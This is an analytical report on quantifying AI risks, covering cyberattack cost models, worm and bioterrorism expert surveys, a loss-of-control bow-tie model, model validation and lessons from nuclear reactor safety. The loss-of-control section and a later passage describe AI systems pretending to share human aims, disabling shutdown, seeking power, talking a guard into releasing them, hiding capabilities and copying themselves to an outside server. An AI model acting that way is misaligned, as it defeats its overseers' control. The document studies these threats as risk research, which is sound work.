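Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for the steps in cyberattacks where AI could save attackers the most time, effort or expertise. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they analysed over 12,000 real instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team, and derived seven typical attack chains from them.

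Suppose an attack has three steps that cost $1,000, $50,000 and $4,000. If AI cuts the cost of the first step by 90%, the whole attack becomes 2% cheaper, whereas the same cut to the second step makes it 82% cheaper. A test of the second step is therefore much more informative about risk, even if AI is equally good at both.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI models of early 2025 were unlikely on their own to give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing tests did not adequately cover some important steps, such as staying hidden in a network. Their approach does not produce a probability or a yearly loss. Their records are a better guide to what attackers do with AI than an expert's guesses, but they include only activity that Google could detect, so they probably under-represent attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

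Including attackers' costs could also improve SaferAI's models, because costs help explain how many people attack. In SaferAI's baseline, an attempt on a small firm brings in an average of 6.4% of $165,000, or about $10,600 in ransom. A gang that spends $12,000 on each attempt loses money and will probably stop. If AI reduced the cost to $6,000, that gang and others like it would make a profit. The number of attackers could therefore jump once an attempt cost less than it brought in on average, even if AI improved gradually.

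### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), published by GovAI, models a rarer and more damaging kind of attack, in which worms destroy or encrypt data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two worst cases, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Two such attacks since 2009 suggest a probability of about 13% a year and an expected loss of very roughly $1 billion a year.

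The main obstacle to building such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way of taking over widely used software without any action by its users. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months of full-time work. The respondents were also to assume that the AI was an open-weight model without safeguards. Their median answers were:

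| Estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With the supposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model from separate estimates of how many attackers could carry out an attack, how willing they would be to do so, and how much damage would follow. In the model, the hypothetical AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The 90% intervals span one to two orders of magnitude, and the respondents disagreed about which attackers would cause most of the damage.

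Having both kinds of estimate helps with a dispute about SaferAI's method. A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers described the AI model to them and asked for the total damage. The commenter said that multiplying many small estimates adds little and misses effects such as a surge of attacks once an attack becomes attractive. SaferAI replied in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that a standard textbook cites three older studies in which breaking a question down gave better estimates. It conceded that those studies may not apply to AI, but added that a total alone would not show where the risk comes from.

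The worm study gives SaferAI some support. When asked directly for total damage without further AI progress, respondents gave figures about ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti consider implausible. Extreme cases may be part of the reason. The median expert put the probability of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.095%. If such damage averaged $3 trillion to $5 trillion, it alone would add about $3 billion to $5 billion to expected yearly damage. Few people can tell whether such a probability should be 0.1% or 0.01%. The answers to the direct questions still agreed with each other about the relative effect of AI, a two- to fivefold increase.

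Respondents also estimated the effect of two policies. One was to keep the model proprietary, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks. The other was to give selected defenders unrestricted access four months before an open-weight release. The median expert and median superforecaster both expected each policy to reduce the risk, but individual estimates of the reduction varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

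The study's weaknesses are its small sample (17 to 21 respondents in each wave) and its age. In the survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late. They say it is hard to rule out that a model like Claude Mythos would already reach that level if someone released it openly without safeguards.

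Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the worm forecasts, because even if the chance of a $10 billion worm were 41% a year, about 92% of two-month periods would pass without one. GPT-5.5 is also a proprietary model with safeguards, so its launch did not meet the survey's conditions.

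### Biological attack

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. It asked for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answers were:

| Situation | Probability per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
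|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same AI, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The ten-year figures assume a constant yearly probability. The safeguards were mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and proprietary AI models protected against jailbreaks. The experts expected these together to remove about 90% of the added risk. An equally capable open-weight model would undo part of that benefit, but screening would still work because it does not depend on which AI model a customer used.

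Luca Righetti made a separate estimate for GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), using historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates who could produce a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He put the additional harm at about 12,000 deaths a year on average, or $100 billion in damage.

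Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the added probability of 0.85% gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected harm therefore depends as much on the assumed size of a rare epidemic as on what AI does, and evaluating AI models cannot help estimate that size.

The two studies' estimates are fairly close, at a fivefold and a nearly sevenfold increase. This is some reassurance, though both rely on expert judgement about events with almost no precedent. However, their conditions lead to different conclusions about the present. The institute's experts mostly did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests with the non-profit SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Righetti's condition concerns what people can do in practice, and the mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices found no gain in practical ability for the whole workflow. This makes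 a rise of 10 percentage points unlikely for those novices and models.

An analyst in late 2025 could therefore have cited a written test to argue for a yearly risk of 1.5%, or the laboratory trial to argue for one near the baseline. The trial deserves more weight for the models it covered because it measured something closer to the harm, but it is much less informative about the stronger models released since.

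### Loss of control

A June 2026 preprint applies a bow-tie model to the loss of human control over AI. The model's central event is "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency" by 2070. The median probability is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. This estimate is for loss of control, not for human extinction, which is one of the possible consequences on the right-hand side of the diagram.

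On the left-hand side, six threats each have a starting probability and two or three safeguards that might stop them. To get a threat's contribution, the model multiplies its starting probability by the probability that every safeguard fails:

| Threat | Starting probability | All safeguards fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
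| AI only pretends to share human aims | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an obedient AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4%. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure because some ranges extend further above their central values than below them.

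Misuse has the lowest starting probability but makes the second-largest contribution, because the model includes only two safeguards against it and three against every other threat. A third safeguard that worked half the time would halve its contribution, so the result depends partly on how many safeguards the modellers listed. The model also treats the threats as separate even though they overlap, since an AI that pretends to share human aims might well also disable its shutdown mechanisms.

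The inputs came from books, reports, surveys of AI researchers and online discussions, and the modellers often had to infer numbers that their sources did not contain. For example, they assumed that attempts to contain an AI in an isolated computer fail 50% to 70% of the time. They based this partly on a series of role-playing games in which a person played the AI and tried to talk a guard into letting it out. Such games may show that people can be persuaded, but they cannot be used to estimate how often containment of real systems would fail up to 2070.

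Some of the sources were estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, including the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in ten. The preprint cites its result's agreement with expert estimates as support for the model, but this agreement is not independent evidence, because a model built partly from those estimates would be expected to agree with them.

The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws all 23 inputs on the left-hand side independently, so a pessimistic value for one input is usually largely offset by an optimistic value for another. But if the modellers were too optimistic about alignment techniques, they were probably too optimistic about containment and monitoring as well. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives a probability of about 4%, and setting them all to the high end gives about 30%. Even the preprint's sensitivity test,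 which varied only the six starting probabilities, produced results from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range that extends well beyond the 90% interval. None of these ranges accounts for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and concludes that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases even after control was lost. That conclusion rests on a mistake, because the score already factors in the roughly 13% chance of losing control. Dividing the score by that chance gives a severity of about 14 once control is lost. This exceeds 10 because the preprint's formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The inputs imply that, after a loss of control, safeguards would fail to prevent human disempowerment or extinction about 23% of the time and the permanent lock-in of non-human values about 39% of the time.

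An earlier model shows more clearly how much experts disagree. It uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and the probabilities that several reviewers gave to each step. The median of the reviewers' results was about 9%. According to a distribution fitted to their answers, about one expert in ten would give a probability above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. The model can't determine which reviewer is right, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would learn more from that spread than from an interval three percentage points wide.

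## Testing and updating a risk model

When SaferAI summarised its cyber project in 2026, it had not yet checked the nine models against real incidents. The worst harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, have never happened, so models of them cannot be checked this way. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the outcomes that could validate a model of a catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. Analysts can still test parts of a model and look at how a similar model performed over several decades in nuclear power.

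### Comparing a model with observations

A harm may be rare even though some of the steps towards it are common. For example, researchers can observe a hundred novice hackers attempting one step of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, although they cannot observe a hundred such attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of these trials with the risk model's estimates before putting the results into the model. Once analysts have used a trial to set a value, they cannot also use it to test that value. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

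Researchers can also check a risk model against security companies' records. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can complete all of BountyBench, each criminal group will make many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals steal a victim's data as well as encrypting it. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. The result would be hard to interpret because AI models and attack patterns are changing at the same time. Something other than AI could cause an increase, and better defences could hide the effect of AI.

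Even if every step matches the observations, the total may be wrong, as it was when the retailer overlooked the skilled fraudsters who get past both safeguards.

A back-test catches this kind of error by comparing the whole model's output with records from past years that were not used to build it. The retailer's simple model predicts 4.8 successful frauds a year. Suppose the records for a year outside the original data show 12. If the model were right, the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.4%, so the retailer should reject it. The version with skilled fraudsters predicts 15.6, so 12 would not be unusual. But the same records provide almost no information about the rare leak of customer data, which accounts for most of the retailer's expected loss. Models of cyberattacks are also hard to back-test because, according to Jackson and colleagues, sources differ widely on how much damage past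 attacks did, so a model may match one record and contradict another.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to refute than predictions that use words such as "significantly". This is true only if the predicted range is narrow enough. SaferAI's 90% range for ransomware against small firms is so wide that losses could halve or rise tenfold from the baseline and still fall within it.

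### Sensitivity analysis and duplicate models

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. The retailer's simple model gives an expected loss of $24,000, which changes as follows:

| Input | Range tried | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,200 to 6,000 | $12,000 to $60,000 |
| Agent's approval rate | 1% to 3.4% | $12,000 to $40,800 |
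| Second check's miss rate for claims that fooled the agent | 5% to 32.5% | $12,000 to $78,000 |

The retailer should therefore start by measuring the last input. Jackson and colleagues add that an error in an input matters less if large changes in that input barely affect the result. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least internally coherent, but it may still be wrong about the world. For example, the simple model omits the data leak, so the table has no row for it.

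Analysts can also have two teams model the same risk separately. If the results differ, the teams can look for the assumption responsible. Similar results should raise confidence, though Murray and colleagues caution that both methods may be wrong. This shared error is most likely when both teams relied on the same experts or data. Jackson and colleagues note that models with very different totals may still point to the same safeguard as the most helpful, which is enough for some decisions.

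Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Suppose the retailer gives its two versions equal weight at first. A year with 12 frauds is about 28 times as likely under the version with skilled fraudsters, so that version's weight rises from 50% to about 97%. There is no such record for comparing two models of an unprecedented catastrophe, so their weights stay close to those the analyst chose at the start.

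### Planted errors

Reviewers help guard against mistakes in a risk model, and Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert. They took a ransomware scenario with 12 probabilities, altered three, rewrote the reasons given for those three to match, and sent the scenario to the expert.

| Step | Original | Altered | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high"; perhaps 60% |
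| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "a little high, too" |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | not a significant obstacle for attackers |

The expert objected to all three altered values, and each objection pointed toward the original value. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but one reviewer and three errors are too little evidence for that. The team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he was looking for them. Two of his objections were mild, and someone who called every number a little high would have made both. Murray and colleagues do not report what he thought of the nine unaltered values, so readers cannot tell how often he objected to numbers the team believed. Even if all three objections count as clear catches, a reviewer who notices only 37% of errors would catch all three about 5%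 of the time.

The test also treats the team's original numbers as correct, although the team had marked the evidence for all three as weak. If the reviewer and the team shared a mistaken belief, he would have approved the mistake.

The altered values illustrate why reviewers should examine each step. The three original values together give a 31.5% chance of success, and the altered ones still give 19% because their errors partly cancel. A reviewer who saw only the total might well have accepted the 19% figure.

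### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power provides the longest test of a probabilistic model of rare disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees to analyse American reactors. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way, which for core melts gives a range from once in 4,000 to once in 100,000 reactor-years.

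The operating record was too short to confirm such a low figure. Commercial reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only that the rate was below about one in 67 per reactor-year, so the remaining factor of 300 depended on the model. The executive summary nevertheless confidently compared reactors with other dangers. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people.

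After critics attacked the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the uncertainty ranges "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had too little data for many inputs, could not quantify common causes properly, and used some incorrect statistical methods. Other choices had probably made the risk look too high, such as not counting operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The group could not determine which errors were larger, or therefore whether the estimate was too high or too low. Lewis agreed on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

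Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute and was more favourable to reactors. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error ranges 13 times too small, so both reviews agreed that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident.

In January 1979, NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent Congress the agency's response. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It kept the method and supported wider use of probabilistic assessment where the data were good enough. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the principal basis for a regulatory decision. Staff comparing nuclear power with other risks had to mention how hard it is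 to be confident in estimates far lower than experience can confirm.

The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the agency's short history of the affair, *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 a new NRC chairman considered it important for licensing and setting research priorities.

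The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the study as prophetic. The study's ranking of causes deserves much of that praise. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the Three Mile Island accident that the NRC was neglecting these findings, so nobody read them into the study with hindsight. But the accident did not confirm the study's estimated frequency of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of this type had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, and at the estimated rate the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%.

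### What the accident record shows

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The count depends on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, Japan, are one event or three. The rate is therefore between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000 per reactor-year, or four to ten times the 1975 estimate for core melts.

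The comparison is imperfect because Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors of two water-cooled types, and the Chernobyl reactor had a different design. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima as one event leaves two accidents. At the 1975 rate, the chance of at least two in 15,000 reactor-years is about 17%, so the estimate may have been too low, but the record does not rule it out. Science Applications' view fits the record much less well, because if the true rate were 12 times lower, the chance of at least two accidents would be only about 0.2%.

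The size of accidents is a more serious problem for the models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* reports that probabilistic studies predicted a thin tail of losses, while actual losses have a heavy one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that the 2011 Fukushima accident alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage. A back-test at the end of 2010 would have covered more than six decades of accidents and missed most of the damage. Fukushima was caused by an earthquake and tsunami, and Lewis and colleagues had doubted the 1975 conclusion that earthquakes contributed negligibly to the risk.

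### Estimating the parts or the total

Rasmussen's team identified the causes of accidents more successfully than it estimated their total frequency. That result is relevant to a dispute under SaferAI's 2026 forum post. A critic preferred to ask experts directly for total harm, while SaferAI defended dividing its model into many parts because the parts show where the risk comes from. Experts who estimate the total can allow for effects that the model omits, such as companies improving their defences as losses mount, or governments intervening. SaferAI also argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic replied that if experts agree about every part but not about the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the parts, and the model hides that disagreement.

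SaferAI replied that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions make them consider the same attack, so they disagree only about the values they assign to it. SaferAI conceded that it had not tested whether narrow questions still help after the estimates are multiplied.

Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of ten when they estimate a total directly, and by a factor of two when they estimate each of the four parts that multiply to give it. If the errors in the parts are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16, which is worse than estimating the total directly. Experts who overrate AI's usefulness will probably do so for every part, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

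There is little direct evidence. The three older studies that SaferAI cited and GovAI's worm survey give some support for breaking questions into smaller ones, but they do not show that SaferAI's totals are accurate.

The critic has a strong point about hidden disagreement, as the refund agent example shows. Two fraud specialists might agree on 2,400 claims, a 2% approval rate, a 10% miss rate and $5,000 per fraud, yet one might expect yearly losses of $24,000 and the other $78,000. They differ because only the second believes that the same skilled fraudsters get past both safeguards. A model that multiplies the four agreed numbers would give $24,000, and the specialists would appear to agree. Breaking the question into parts locates a disagreement only if the model includes the disputed part. Analysts should therefore also ask experts to estimate the total, and treat a large gap between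 that estimate and the model's result as a sign that something is missing. SaferAI hopes to do this, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

### Updating a failure rate

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to move an estimate when new evidence arrives. The calculation is easy with a Beta distribution, which is one reason Murray and colleagues chose it. The retailer's agent approved 10 of 500 fraudulent claims in tests, so the retailer described the approval rate *p* by a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 490. Suppose investigators then find that the agent approved 20 of 500 fraudulent claims in real use.

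1. Before the new evidence, the weight on each possible rate is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)⁴⁸⁹. (Each exponent is one less than the parameter.)
2. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 20 approvals and 480 refusals is proportional to p²⁰(1 − p)⁴⁸⁰.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives p²⁹(1 − p)⁹⁶⁹.
4. This is a Beta distribution with parameters 30 and 970, so the new mean is 30/1,000 = 3%.

The retailer only has to add the new approvals to the first parameter and the new refusals to the second. The 95% range moves from 1–3.4% to about 2–4.1%.

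The calculation treats a test claim and a real claim as equally informative. If real fraudsters use tricks that the tests didn't include, 3% blends two different rates, and the 4% from real use is the better estimate.

### When old evidence loses value

A risk estimate can become outdated when the system changes. Rasmussen's team warned readers not to apply its 1975 accident rate to the reactors of 2000, because it expected designs to improve. Wheatley and colleagues later found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. An AI developer may replace a model within months, which leaves far less time to notice such changes than the decades nuclear engineers had.

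An analyst can reduce the weight of old evidence without discarding it. Suppose the retailer installs a new AI model and decides to count ten old claims as one new claim. The parameters fall from 30 and 970 to 3 and 97. The mean is still 3%, but the 95% range widens to between about 0.6% and 7%. If the new model then approves 8 of 100 fraudulent test claims, the estimate rises to 11/200, or 5.5%. With the old evidence at full weight, the estimate would have been about 3.5%. The factor of ten is a judgement, so the retailer should also try other factors. If the new model works very differently, the old record may deserve no weight.

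Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions, evidence and level of confidence behind every value in a model, so that the people who maintain it can tell which values need revising. They report that workshop participants broadly agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger revisions and that a fixed schedule is not enough. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, new test results, and the failure of a core assumption.

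For SaferAI's cyber models, an annual review would have come about eight months after AI had solved all of Anthropic's version of Cybench.

The retailer can also set a numerical trigger for reviewing the model. It expects 3.9 successful frauds a quarter, including those by skilled fraudsters. If it reviews the model whenever it finds nine or more in a quarter, chance alone will cause a review about once every 13 years. If the true rate tripled, the retailer would have an 82% chance of reaching the trigger in the first quarter, provided it discovers the frauds.

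## Choosing and combining frameworks

The retailer's deterministic analysis showed that a faulty refund agent can lose at most $100,000 between checks if it pays refunds from a limited account. Its probabilistic model estimated ordinary fraud losses at $78,000 a year. Which result is more useful depends on what the retailer has to decide and what it can find out.

### When each framework is justified

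A deterministic analysis needs a worst case that the analyst can bound, and a probabilistic model needs frequencies that somebody can estimate. An AI system may offer both, one or neither:

| | Analyst can estimate frequencies | Analyst cannot estimate frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst can bound the worst case | either framework works (refunds from a limited account) | deterministic analysis (a new agent in a sealed test network) |
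| Analyst cannot bound the worst case | probabilistic modelling, with close attention to the tail (AI-written phishing emails) | neither can show that the system is safe (open weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon) |

A developer that can do neither may be able to change the system. If it has not yet released the weights, it can keep them private and give access only to laboratories it has vetted. It can then count the users and record what they ask, and so begin to measure some frequencies.

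The size of the worst case matters too. If the retailer could easily afford to lose $100,000, it would not need to know how often that might happen. If the same loss would close the business, the retailer might refuse to run the risk, however unlikely the loss was. Probabilities are most useful between these extremes, for example if the retailer could bear such a loss once in 50 years but not every other year.

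Deterministic analysis suits a decision to pass or reject a system but is a poor way to compare systems that pass. Suppose the retailer has $20,000 to spend. It could buy a separate receipt reader for the second check, which would halve skilled fraudsters' chance of getting past that check. Or it could pay staff to review refunds more often, which would let it halve the account limit to $50,000. Both designs meet the $100,000 criterion. The receipt reader would cut the expected yearly loss from $78,000 to $41,700 but leave the largest possible loss unchanged. More frequent reviews would halve the largest loss but do little about ordinary frauds, which rarely come near the limit. The retailer should therefore buy the receipt reader if it cares about its average costs, but pay for the reviews if it might not survive a bad week.

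### Six levels of analysis

The six-level scale from Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996) can help an analyst match the method to the data. The table applies it to the refund agent, using the simple model without skilled fraudsters or data leaks for levels 3 to 5:

| Level | Result | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the hazard | the agent can approve fraudulent claims |
| 1 | the worst case | fraudsters collect the full daily cap all year: $18.25 million |
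| 2 | a plausible upper bound | staff stop a faulty agent within two days: $100,000 |
| 3 | a single best estimate | $24,000 a year |
| 4 | one risk curve | a 14% chance of losing $50,000 or more in a year |
| 5 | a family of risk curves | that chance is 0.02%, 2.5% or 49%, depending on the true approval rate |

Levels 1 and 2 are deterministic, and levels 3 to 5 are probabilistic. Higher levels generally need more data, so it makes sense to stop at the first level that is enough to make the decision. If a person could approve every refund at almost no cost, the retailer could introduce that rule at level 0. If the retailer only wants to budget for fraud, it can stop at level 3. At level 5, the retailer learns that its chance of a bad year depends mostly on a rate it has not measured well, so it should run more tests before it buys anything.

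Much published work on AI is at the lower levels. A capability threshold is barely above level 0, because it identifies a hazard without bounding the harm. SaferAI's cyber models fall between levels 3 and 4, since they give a distribution for the average yearly damage but not for the damage in any one year.

Data are scarcest for the gravest harms, so it is hard to follow the advice of Touzet and colleagues to use the higher levels for high-stakes decisions. A level 5 analysis of loss of control that reported its full uncertainty might produce curves ranging from almost no risk to tens of percent. Decision-makers would learn that the estimate is too uncertain to base a decision on. A level 2 analysis of which computers, accounts and machines the system could reach might then help them more.

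### Must some probabilities be zero?

Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, in varying proportions. Banks rely mainly on probabilities, with stress tests as a backstop, while the US Navy's submarine programme uses probabilities only for new technologies. Aviation moved towards probabilistic methods between the late 1990s and the 2010s, after regulators recognised that compliance with design rules did not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and technology interacted badly. Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI also needs both: deterministic guarantees for the most severe harms and probabilistic estimates for the rest.

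This precedent applies less well to AI. Engineers can supply deterministic evidence about a hull or a cooling pump because they know how it works, and Touzet and colleagues agree that AI developers lack comparable knowledge of their models. A regulator who demanded proof today would either ban these systems in effect or have to accept weaker evidence. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI designs that people can verify, which may be the right long-term answer but does not help a regulator decide about a model due for release next month.

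No evidence could meet the demand that the probability of the gravest harms "*must* be zero". By the 3/n rule, a billion trials without harm still leave an upper bound of three in a billion on its probability. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a proof's world model is wrong in a way that matters, the proof on its own guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most one in 1,000. Aviation also sets its limit for catastrophic failures above zero, at one in a billion flight hours.

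Taken literally, the claim would also make many decisions impossible. A government choosing between two policies would have to reject both if each left any chance of catastrophe.

The claim is easier to defend as a rule for making decisions. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar tradition in arms control, where chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines are banned because their risks are considered intolerable. Such a rule protects people from bad estimates. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and that it will save 50,000 lives. On these figures, the release looks justified. But if the true chance is one in 10,000, the expected deaths are 800,000, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for an event without precedent. A regulator could refuse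 to weigh such arguments and require two independent limits on every known route to the harm. This would be more practical than requiring a probability of zero, because inspectors can check whether the limits are in place but cannot check that a probability is zero.

Touzet and colleagues make a better argument for the mixed approach in a footnote. They expect risk models to become less useful once AI models exceed the benchmarks or hide what they can do, and they expect fixed limits to become necessary at roughly the same level of capability. Probabilistic estimates would then be least reliable for the systems that matter most.

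Fixed limits also make probabilistic analysis easier. If the retailer has a sound limit on its refund account, an analyst estimating the chance of a loss above $100,000 only has to consider how the limit could fail, not every way the agent could go wrong. Suppose the retailer adds a second limit, and each fails in 1% of years. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if one administrator's password controls both, and thieves obtain it in 0.2% of years, the limits will fail together about once in 480 years, nearly always because of the password. The retailer should therefore separate the passwords before paying for a third limit.

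### When to leave out the numbers

Paté-Cornell favours quantitative analysis but accepts a qualitative judgement when the right action is obvious or there is no time for anything else, as when a surgeon or pilot faces an emergency. Similarly, a company that finds its AI model copying itself to an outside server does not need to calculate a risk curve before cutting the connection.

Numbers can do harm when the evidence behind them is poor. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give figures too much weight, especially when they look precise. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts, reported by Jackson and colleagues, doubted that present data justify very detailed models. A detailed model can look accurate even when its result depends on poorly supported assumptions. The Reactor Safety Study's comparison of reactor accidents with meteorites misled people in this way.

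Analysts can judge whether a risk estimate is useful by checking whether the decision changes within the estimate's plausible range. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.1%. If experts' estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, the estimates differ by a factor of ten but all support buying the safeguard. If they run from 0.001% to 5% and no evidence can narrow them, reporting an average of 1% would hide that nobody knows whether the safeguard is worth buying. The buyer might still choose it out of caution, but should not present that choice as the result of a calculation.

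Verbal ratings can also hide disagreement, since two reviewers may both call an event "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 30%. Paté-Cornell objects that verbal assessments do not allow a rational comparison of risks and generally ignore dependence between events. She gives the example of three storms that converged off the coast of Maine and did far more damage than they would have done one after another.

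One intermediate option is to rank threats roughly, as the UK's National Risk Register does by placing threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Another is to build a model's structure without adding numbers, which Jackson and colleagues point out already reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks. For the refund agent, a diagram with arrows from "fraudster's skill" to both safeguards would have shown the retailer its main problem before anyone estimated a probability.

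### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which a system is unacceptable, gives a probabilistic model something like the acceptance criterion of a deterministic analysis. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how three countries apply the idea to nuclear power. US operators must show that the chance of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter. The UK relies less on numbers and expects operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes.

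The two approaches can lead to different decisions. If the retailer's threshold were an expected loss of $100,000 a year, it could stop reducing risk at $78,000. Under the British principle, it would also have to buy the $20,000 receipt reader, because the reader saves $36,300 a year.

A risk threshold is hard to interpret unless it specifies what it applies to. Aviation's limit applies to each dangerous failure condition separately. If an airliner had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, one of them would occur about once in ten million flight hours. A limit for each AI model would likewise not cap the combined risk from all models. If 20 models each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 18%.

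The threshold must also specify how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of at least $1 billion in damage, and analysts are 70% confident that a system's true chance is 0.2% and 30% confident that it is 3%. The system fails if the rule uses the mean, which is 1.04%, but passes if it uses the median, which is 0.2%. It would also fail a rule that required 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, since the analysts are only 70% confident of that. Choosing between these rules means deciding how cautious to be, and analysts cannot make that decision for everyone else.

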